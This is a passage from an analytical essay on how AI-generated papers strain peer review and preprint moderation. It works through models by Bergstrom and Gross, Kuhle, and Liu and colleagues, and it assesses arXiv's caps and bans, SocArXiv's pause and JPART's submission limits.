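*Will anyone review this paper?* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2025) describes how strain on peer review can reinforce itself. Authors usually have some idea how good their paper is, and good reviewing discourages them from sending a weak one to a top journal, since a rejection wastes months. Suppose that publishing there is worth five times the time and effort an author spends submitting. Submitting then makes sense only with at least a 20% chance of acceptance, so an author whose weak paper has a 10% chance will send it elsewhere. But if overworked reviewers become more erratic, that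 chance might rise to 25%, and the author will submit. The extra submissions add to the reviewers' work and make them more erratic still. Anything that makes submitting easier or cheaper also encourages authors to submit weak papers.

Bergstrom and Gross doubt that this will continue until every author submits every paper, though in principle it could. They told UW News that peer review "isn't going to suddenly collapse", but they expect a few more cracks in the literature. They worry most that editors who cannot find reviewers will turn to AI.

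They also suggest that universities judge candidates on their best two or three papers, which would remove much of the reason to write the rest. The information scientist Vincent Larivière makes a similar complaint about counting papers. He told The Verge that it steers researchers towards small, safe problems, and asked, "Of course we need more science, but do we need more papers?" (Dzieza (2026), in *AI research papers are getting better*, reports the interview.)

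### Readers who ignore most papers

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow. Scientists already ignore most of what journals publish. *The Coming Apocalypse for Scientific Publishing*, a blog post whose author is alarmed about AI, describes a mass of worthless papers that rarely appear in searches "because no one wants to see them". A researcher who reads ten papers out of 100 can perhaps read ten out of 1,000 just as easily.

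Editors and reviewers don't have this option. Somebody has to look at a submission, however briefly, before readers get the chance to ignore it.

Readers also need some way to decide what to ignore. In Kuhle's model, a reader can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking. Each author has a reputation, which is the chance that one of their papers is right. Suppose that using a correct result is worth 1 to the reader, using a wrong one is worth −2, and checking always reveals the truth but takes time worth 0.2. If an author is right 80% of the time, trusting is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average and checking is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the reader checks. At 95%, trusting is worth 0.85 and checking only 0.75, so the reader trusts. At 10%, trusting and checking are both worth less than zero, so the reader ignores the paper.

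More papers compete for the same hours when writing is cheap, so each hour becomes more valuable and each check more costly. With the same values, the reader's choices change like this:

| Cost of a check | Ignores authors below | Checks authors between | Trusts authors above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 20% and 90% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% and 75% | 75% |
| 0.67 | 67% | nobody | 67% |

Readers still ignore most papers, but they increasingly decide which ones to ignore by the author's name. They therefore miss careful work by newcomers and overlook mistakes by famous scientists. This is the best reply to the objection that bad papers do no harm because nobody reads them, since it explains how careful work could still lose out.

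Reviewers do respond to authors' names. In an experiment that Kuhle cites, reviewers assessed a paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior co-author. Of those who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's. The experiment took place before ChatGPT's release, so it shows the habit that the model assumes, but not that AI has strengthened it. Newcomers may also find other ways to get their papers read, such as sharing data and code that make their work easier to check.

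### When software does the reading

A reader who has no time can ask an AI to summarise the literature, including the papers that people ignore. Kuhle considers a summary that reports the majority view on a question. If 1,000 authors work independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority will almost certainly be right. The majority becomes less reliable when many of them take their answer from the same AI.

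Suppose this AI is wrong and 300 of the 1,000 papers repeat its answer. Of the 700 independent papers, about 560 are right and 140 are wrong, so the correct answer still wins by about 560 to 440. If 400 papers repeat the AI's answer, about 480 are right and 520 are wrong, so the summary gives the wrong answer. Once more than 37.5% of papers repeat the AI's mistake, everyone who asks for a summary gets the same wrong answer.

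AI review can make this worse. In the case with 300 copied papers, suppose that an AI reviewer shares the error, accepting every paper that agrees with the error and only half of those that disagree. About 280 correct papers survive, against 440 wrong ones. The rejected papers would have corrected the summary. Kuhle suggests that summaries should also draw on unreviewed preprints, which would restore the correct majority here but not in the case with 400 copies.

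Real summaries do more than count the papers on each side, and a good one gives a large trial more weight than a small survey. Different models also make somewhat different mistakes. But Kuhle cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) uses the term "epistemic pollution" for unreliable work that looks legitimate and contaminates the systems scientists depend on, including citation records and the text on which developers train new models. A paper stays in these systems even if a reader ignores it.

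### A game between authors and reviewers

Liu and colleagues model crowding out as an evolutionary game, in which people gradually switch to whatever behaviour currently benefits them more. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which they design around what reviewers reward, and exploratory research, which aims at discovery, though reviewers may not appreciate it. Reviewers choose between a quick assessment, based on easily judged signs of merit such as presentation, and a careful one that checks the important claims. People can do any of these with or without AI.

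Let x be the share of authors who do acceptance-oriented research and y the share of assessments that are quick. The model rests on two differences in payoff:

- An author's gain from acceptance-oriented research, compared with exploratory research, is α + βy.
- A reviewer's gain from a quick assessment, compared with a careful one, is γ + κx.

The number α is the author's gain when every assessment is careful, combining the work saved with any difference in the chance of acceptance, and β is how much that gain grows if every assessment becomes quick. For reviewers, γ is the gain when every author does exploratory research, and κ is how much it grows when all authors switch and add to the reviewers' workload. More people adopt a behaviour when its gain is positive, and fewer do when it is negative.

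To illustrate with invented numbers, let α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.5. The author's gain is zero when −0.2 + 0.5y = 0, so the threshold y\* is 0.4, and authors gain from acceptance-oriented research if more than 40% of assessments are quick. The reviewer's gain is zero when −0.3 + 0.5x = 0, so the threshold x\* is 0.6, and reviewers gain from quick assessment if more than 60% of authors do acceptance-oriented research.

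Suppose a field starts with 30% of its authors doing acceptance-oriented research and 20% of its assessments quick. An author's gain from acceptance-oriented research is then −0.1, and a reviewer's gain from a quick assessment is −0.15. Both behaviours become less common, which lowers both gains further, until nearly everyone does exploratory research and careful reviewing. If the field starts at 80% and 70% instead, the gains are 0.15 and 0.1, and both behaviours spread until nearly everyone adopts them.

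Both extremes are stable, because anyone who changes alone is worse off. An author who switches to exploratory research when every assessment is quick loses 0.3, and a reviewer who switches to careful assessment when every author chases acceptance loses 0.2. Even if they would all prefer the other outcome, none of them has a reason to move first. If a field is above one threshold and below the other, authors and reviewers initially move in opposite directions, and the result depends on where they began and who adjusts faster.

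Suppose AI reduces the effort of writing an acceptance-oriented paper by 0.1 and changes nothing else. Then α rises to −0.1 and y\* falls to 0.2, so authors benefit from writing such papers once a fifth of assessments are quick, instead of two-fifths. Take a field where 70% of authors do acceptance-oriented research and 30% of assessments are quick. Before the change, an author's gain from choosing acceptance-oriented over exploratory research was −0.05, so authors were drifting back to exploratory research and the field might have recovered. After the change, the gain is 0.05. Reviewers gain 0.05 from quick assessment, as they did before, so authors now move toward acceptance-oriented research while reviewers move toward quick assessment.

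If the price fell by more than another 0.1, α would be positive. Researchers would then gain from acceptance-oriented research even if every reviewer were careful, and the good outcome would no longer be stable.

### Why partial reform can fail

Suppose that the field has reached the bad extreme, and a journal pays outside experts to assess half of its papers carefully. Authors now face a quick assessment only half the time, so with the original numbers, their gain from acceptance-oriented research falls from 0.3 to −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. The gain is still positive, so nobody changes, even though the journal has paid for a lot of careful reviewing.

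Exploratory research has a higher payoff than acceptance-oriented papers only if the experts assess more than 60% of papers. Once AI has lowered the cost of acceptance-oriented papers by 0.1, that threshold rises to 80%. The calculation also assumes that the journal can find these experts without taking them from the existing pool of reviewers, which is already too small.

A journal could instead reward careful reviewing. The reward has to exceed 0.2, the most a reviewer can gain from a quick assessment, so a reward of 0.15 would leave the bad outcome stable. Smaller reforms can still keep a field that is near the good outcome from slipping.

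A strong enough reform can be temporary. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, which used illustrative numbers they chose, a reward for careful reviewing had to run for 43 units of time. By then, enough authors and reviewers had changed their behavior that the field kept improving after the reward ended. When the reward ended sooner, the field slid back. These units don't correspond to months or years, so the simulation can't be used to work out how long a journal should offer the reward.

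### What the model assumes

Liu and colleagues did not fit their model to data, and they describe its numbers as illustrative, so it can't show how close any real field is to a threshold, or whether there is one. The model has two stable outcomes only if quick assessment favours acceptance-oriented work strongly enough (β) and such work makes quick assessment attractive enough (κ). Nobody has measured either number. Researchers would have to estimate β by comparing how the two kinds of research fare under quick and careful assessment, and κ by varying reviewers' workload and recording how much checking they do.

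If AI tools make cheap papers easier to check, κ could be zero or negative. When Liu and colleagues set κ to zero in their simulations, the field recovered from both starting points they tried, including one where 80% of authors and reviewers had adopted the bad habits. Someone who expects AI to solve the checking problem is in effect assuming that κ is low.

Liu and colleagues also assumed the harm. In their main example, journals accept 65% of papers at either extreme, so counting publications would reveal no difference. The accepted papers have 40% less scientific value at the bad extreme, but only because Liu and colleagues assumed that an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. When they assumed 1.2 instead, the supposedly bad extreme produced the better outcome. The health papers that repeat one another suggest that 0.6 is closer to the truth in that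 field, but elsewhere a safe, competent paper may be worth more than an exploratory one that fails.

Most of the direct evidence that careful work is already losing out is testimony. Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, now advises students not to go into AI research. "You can't keep up, you can't publish, you can't do good work," he said, according to Futurism. Many AI researchers would probably agree, but the field has also attracted many new people, and a student might find it just as hard to keep up even if all the newcomers' papers were careful.

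## Rules adopted by preprint servers, journals and conferences

Preprint servers, journals and conferences have tightened their rules without waiting to learn whether careful work is losing out. Their rules for authors act on four things:

- Disclosure: authors must state how they used AI.
- Responsibility: authors face a penalty for AI output that they did not check.
- Type: authors may not freely post the kinds of paper that AI makes easiest to mass-produce.
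- Volume: each person may submit only so many papers.

arXiv uses all four. It has asked authors to disclose AI use for some time, and it tightened the other three between October 2025 and October 2026.

### Disclosure

arXiv tells authors to report any significant use of AI text tools in the way their field normally reports its methods. Since 2023, Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, has asked authors to document their use of an LLM in the methods section, though not if they used it only for copy editing. For its 2026 meeting, the machine-learning conference ICLR required authors to disclose any use of an LLM, and could reject a paper without review if they had hidden extensive use.

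Few authors comply with disclosure rules, as the astronomy papers showed. Editors can do little about this because detectors struggle to separate polished text from generated text. Authors who declare using AI also gain nothing and may make reviewers suspicious.

Another weakness of the exemption for copy editing is that a model can change a finding while correcting the grammar, as the essay experiment suggests, and the author would not have to declare using it. Even a full, honest declaration doesn't reduce how much a moderator has to read.

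### Reviews and position papers

In October 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers (papers that argue for an opinion) unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv said it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, 404 Media reported at the time.

Review and position papers were an obvious place to start, because a model can write one without running any experiment. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that many were little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv's formal policy did not change, because it had never listed these papers among the types it accepts. Moderators had let them in at their discretion when they were rare and mostly good. The restriction does not affect ordinary research papers, but arXiv may extend it to other fields if they have the same problem.

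Moderators now only have to look for proof of acceptance, which takes far less time than judging a 60-page survey. But journals and conferences, which were already short of reviewers, now have to do the judging. If peer review takes 100 to 200 days, as Topaz estimates for biomedicine, a survey of a fast-moving subject reaches arXiv three to six months out of date. An author with an unpopular opinion has to persuade reviewers before the argument can appear on arXiv.

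Some reviews and position papers can be posted in other repositories. The Stanford Digital Repository has invited Stanford authors to post theirs there and get a DOI immediately. Authors elsewhere depend on what their own institutions offer.

### A year's ban for unchecked text

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich announced an arXiv penalty for authors who submit AI output without checking it. If arXiv finds "incontrovertible evidence" of this, it bans the authors for a year, and afterwards they may post only papers that a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references, a chatbot's offer to make further changes, and a note to replace illustrative data with real numbers.

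arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later gave CERN Courier (2026) a milder account. After the year is up, authors can ask arXiv to reinstate them. arXiv then demands peer-reviewed papers only in some cases, depending on the offence, and typically drops the demand after three. It finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints.

Dietterich justifies the ban by saying that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper". This is too strong for a single invented reference, which can appear in an otherwise sound paper. The note about illustrative data is much more serious, because it suggests that nobody measured the numbers in the table. Still, arXiv doesn't need to show that a result is wrong to penalise authors who left their checking to others.

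Research-integrity specialists disagreed about whether the ban would work, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed it, saying that the field has many rules but few ways to enforce them. She saw paper mills as the main target and noted that authors can appeal. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University approved of the aim but doubted that arXiv could enforce the ban, because staff have to judge every case and answer every appeal.

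The caseload could be large. After ChatGPT's release, the share of arXiv papers with a few untraceable references rose by 3.6 percentage points. An increase of that size would mean about 1,450 more such papers among the 40,363 submissions of September 2026. Software can flag untraceable references, but it also flags many real ones, so a person has to check each flagged reference.

Richardson argues that if arXiv punishes only a few offenders, the rest have little reason to change. This is true of a paper mill that can submit its next paper under another customer's name. But if a scientist has heard of the ban and wants to keep using arXiv, even weak enforcement should be enough reason to check references. Suppose an author has a one-in-twenty chance of a year's ban for a paper with an invented reference. The expected loss is about 18 days without arXiv, while checking 30 references takes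 an hour or two.

### Two new papers a month

On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Moderators had previously restricted unusually prolific authors at their own discretion. The limit applies across all subjects, and rejected papers count toward it. A paper counts only toward its submitter's limit, not its co-authors'. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted in a summary of the policy that a limit of three submissions in progress at once dates from 2024.

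In arXiv's announcement, Boboris explained that AI has put in doubt the practical limit on how fast people can write independent papers. She called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out good practice for authors who use AI. The September submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026) reports that arXiv has about 300 volunteer moderators, so each had about 135 papers to handle that month, on top of their own jobs.

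Dietterich defended the cap as a matter of fairness in a statement that Gault quotes, saying that a few authors take up so much of the moderators' time that good papers by other people can wait for days or weeks. Suppose moderators can handle 100 papers a month, and 60 authors submit one paper each while five others submit 20 each. Of the 160 submissions, more than 60% come from those five people, who therefore get most of the moderators' attention, and 60 papers are left over at the end of the month. With a cap of two papers per author, the total falls to 70, and moderators can handle them all within the month.

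Times Higher Education reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap. That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with an average increase of about 2.8% a month over the previous two years. There is no sign yet that growth has slowed, although October's total might have been higher without the cap. If nobody exceeded the limit, at least 21,076 different people submitted papers that month.

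The example suggests one way submissions could keep rising. If each of the five prolific authors has nine co-authors who take turns submitting, all 100 of their papers still get submitted. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would do this. But total submissions are a poor measure of whether the cap works. It was meant to free moderators' time, so better measures are how long a good paper waits and how many bad ones moderators have to reject.

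Avasthi has made the fullest case against the cap. She objects that arXiv has set the pace of science by how many hours its volunteers can spare. She argues that if a small share of authors causes the trouble, arXiv should act against them, because a general cap also restricts a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, or a student who wants to post the chapters of a thesis. Rejected papers count toward the cap, so authors may hold back unusual work. A paper mill can also get around the cap by rotating submitters, as easily as an honest team can.

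Cutts is more sympathetic to the cap because she thinks publishing more is not the same as making progress. She compares it to a pen-pal app that deliberately delays each letter, which led her to think harder about what she wrote. The cap may well lead some scientists to submit only their best two papers each month, but someone who can generate a paper in an afternoon can still submit two without much thought.

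### Pauses and caps elsewhere

In August 2025 the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit, closed its general preprint server to new papers, though authors could still revise existing ones. The server had taken work that no specialist server covered, so its authors had the fewest alternatives. Fourteen servers run by research communities stayed open (Center for Open Science, *Suspension of Submissions to Generalist Preprint Server for Review and Next Steps*, 2025).

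SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped accepting papers about AI for roughly three months from November 2025. Its volunteers turned away papers that tested or proposed AI models or theorised about the future of AI, and considered empirical studies of AI in society case by case. SocArXiv's director, Philip Cohen, writes that the pause was meant to relieve moderators, encourage these authors to submit elsewhere and give the server time to write a policy.

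A paper's topic is a very rough guide to its quality. During the pause, SocArXiv would have refused a careful test of a chatbot's political bias, but the topic restriction would not have excluded a formulaic paper on divorce rates written by a chatbot.

The policy that followed in March 2026 aims to keep out fraudulent research, reduce the volume of LLM-generated text and encourage honest disclosure. Cohen says that people will make the judgments without deferring to automated systems, and that moderators promise fairness but not perfect consistency. He suggests that papers produced by LLMs may be better suited to aiXiv, a server that accepts them.

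SocArXiv's general rules, set out in its *Moderation Policy* (2025), impose a permanent ban for fraud, including faked references and descriptions of research that never took place. Authors who submit AI-produced papers with no original content also face a ban. Each submitter needs a public profile on ORCID, a registry that gives researchers permanent ID numbers. Moderators don't have the capacity to question authors before deciding, so an author with an innocent explanation has to appeal.

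Some journals also limit how many manuscripts an author may submit. In July 2026 the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* began a one-year trial of a cap, announced by the association behind the journal, PMRA (2026). For the rest of 2026, an author may submit at most four manuscripts and have at most three rejected without review. From 2027, the limits are three and two a year. Drawing on their own submissions, the editors say they need the cap because AI has made manuscripts much easier to produce, while evaluating them takes as much work as before.

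JPART's cap depends more on the quality of an author's submissions than arXiv's does, because it limits rejections without review. An author whose first two manuscripts are clearly unsuitable cannot submit a third.

### Who gets caught

Suppose one of three co-authors has a chatbot fill in the reference list without telling the others, and two of the references do not exist. Sigurðsson says that arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, so all three could lose access for a year. This seems fair for references, because anyone can look up 30 titles. It would be harsher if the chatbot's mistakes were in a part of the paper that only one co-author understood.

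Joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be authors. Sigurðsson calls adding someone without their knowledge major misconduct, and arXiv would generally report the person who did it to that person's institution. If a large collaboration produced one bad paper, arXiv would not suspend thousands of physicists. It would let the collaboration find and punish the member who posted the paper, and might suspend that member too. Sometimes no member posted it, because outsiders listed the collaboration as an author without telling it.

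A careful, prolific team can mostly work within arXiv's cap of two papers a month per submitter, since seven colleagues who take turns can post 14. The cap hurts careful researchers who work alone. A mathematician with ten computer-checked proofs, for example, would need five months to post them. One person would need 30 years to post the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. It may be reasonable to make OpenAI use its own website, but the cap applies whether or not the work is correct.

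JPART's cap applies to individual authors. If the journal counts every name on a manuscript, a team can't avoid the cap by taking turns as the submitting author, but a professor with five productive students can coauthor only three of their submissions to the journal in a year.

A careful team that writes many papers can also be penalized under the ban on unchecked text. If each paper has a 1 in 200 chance of containing an invented reference that the team missed, a team that posts 40 papers has an 18% chance of at least one (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). Prolific teams therefore benefit most from running every reference list through a checker.

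The main obstacle for newcomers to arXiv is its endorsement requirement. Until January 2026, a first-time author needed only an email address from a reputable university or research institute. According to Jones (2026), the author now needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam, told Jones that the change was a response to a rising number of fraudulent submissions. A doctoral student in a well-known group can ask a supervisor, but someone at a small university where nobody posts to arXiv has to write to strangers, who have little reason to read the paper and may worry about vouching for it.

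The endorsement rule makes the cap harder to evade. A mill that wants to post 100 papers a month needs 50 submitters, and each newcomer among them needs an endorsement. But an honest newcomer faces the same requirement as each of the mill's recruits, and has less practice at getting endorsements.

The last case is an AI-written paper whose references are all real. Suppose an agent writes up another link between a diet score and kidney disease, and someone who has posted to arXiv before runs the references through a checker, deletes the chatbot's remarks and submits it. The paper isn't a review or a position paper, and it contains no incontrovertible evidence. The submitter needs no endorsement, and the paper takes one of the two places allowed that month. The disclosure rule covers it, but only the submitter knows how much the agent did. A moderator can still reject it as uninteresting, though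 moderators have too little time to make that judgment.

SocArXiv's ban on AI-produced papers without original content targets automated, low-quality work. But its basic test is that a paper must at least claim to contribute something original or to review earlier work in an original way, and any chatbot can write such a claim. SocArXiv might also turn away a sound and useful study produced by an AI agent, even if its human author checked every line. It might send the paper to aiXiv, whereas arXiv might accept it.

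### Carelessness and rationing

arXiv's ban and SocArXiv's penalties for faked references target carelessness and fraud. An author can avoid them by doing the work properly, which makes them the fairest rules, but they depend on mistakes that moderators can see and authors can easily remove. Sigurðsson says there is no lack of tools for catching bad papers. The difficulty is the work of testing them and putting them into use, because they don't stay useful for long as AI improves and authors react.

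The caps, the closed server and the pause on AI topics limit submissions regardless of quality. arXiv's rules on reviews and endorsements do this in part, since they sort papers by type and authors by whom they know. Because these limits don't depend on detecting AI use or judging quality, they will work as well against next year's models as against this year's, but they can't favor good papers over bad ones.

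Avasthi proposes replacing arXiv's cap with checks on provenance. Authors would attach their raw data, code and version histories, and software would test whether these support the paper. Well-documented submissions would move quickly, while the rest would wait for a closer look. This would reward careful work. But in the audit of automated research systems, an LLM that had the logs and code was still wrong in 18.5% of cases. At that rate, it would misjudge about 7,500 of the papers arXiv received in September. Such errors would be tolerable if the software only decided which papers a person reads first, but much less so if it decided which papers to reject. Theorists who work with pen and paper would also need another way to qualify for faster handling, such as a computer-checked proof.

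SocArXiv has said it will not enter a technological arms race of this kind. It can manage without one for now because it received only about 500 uploads in a month early in 2026, while arXiv receives about 80 times as many.
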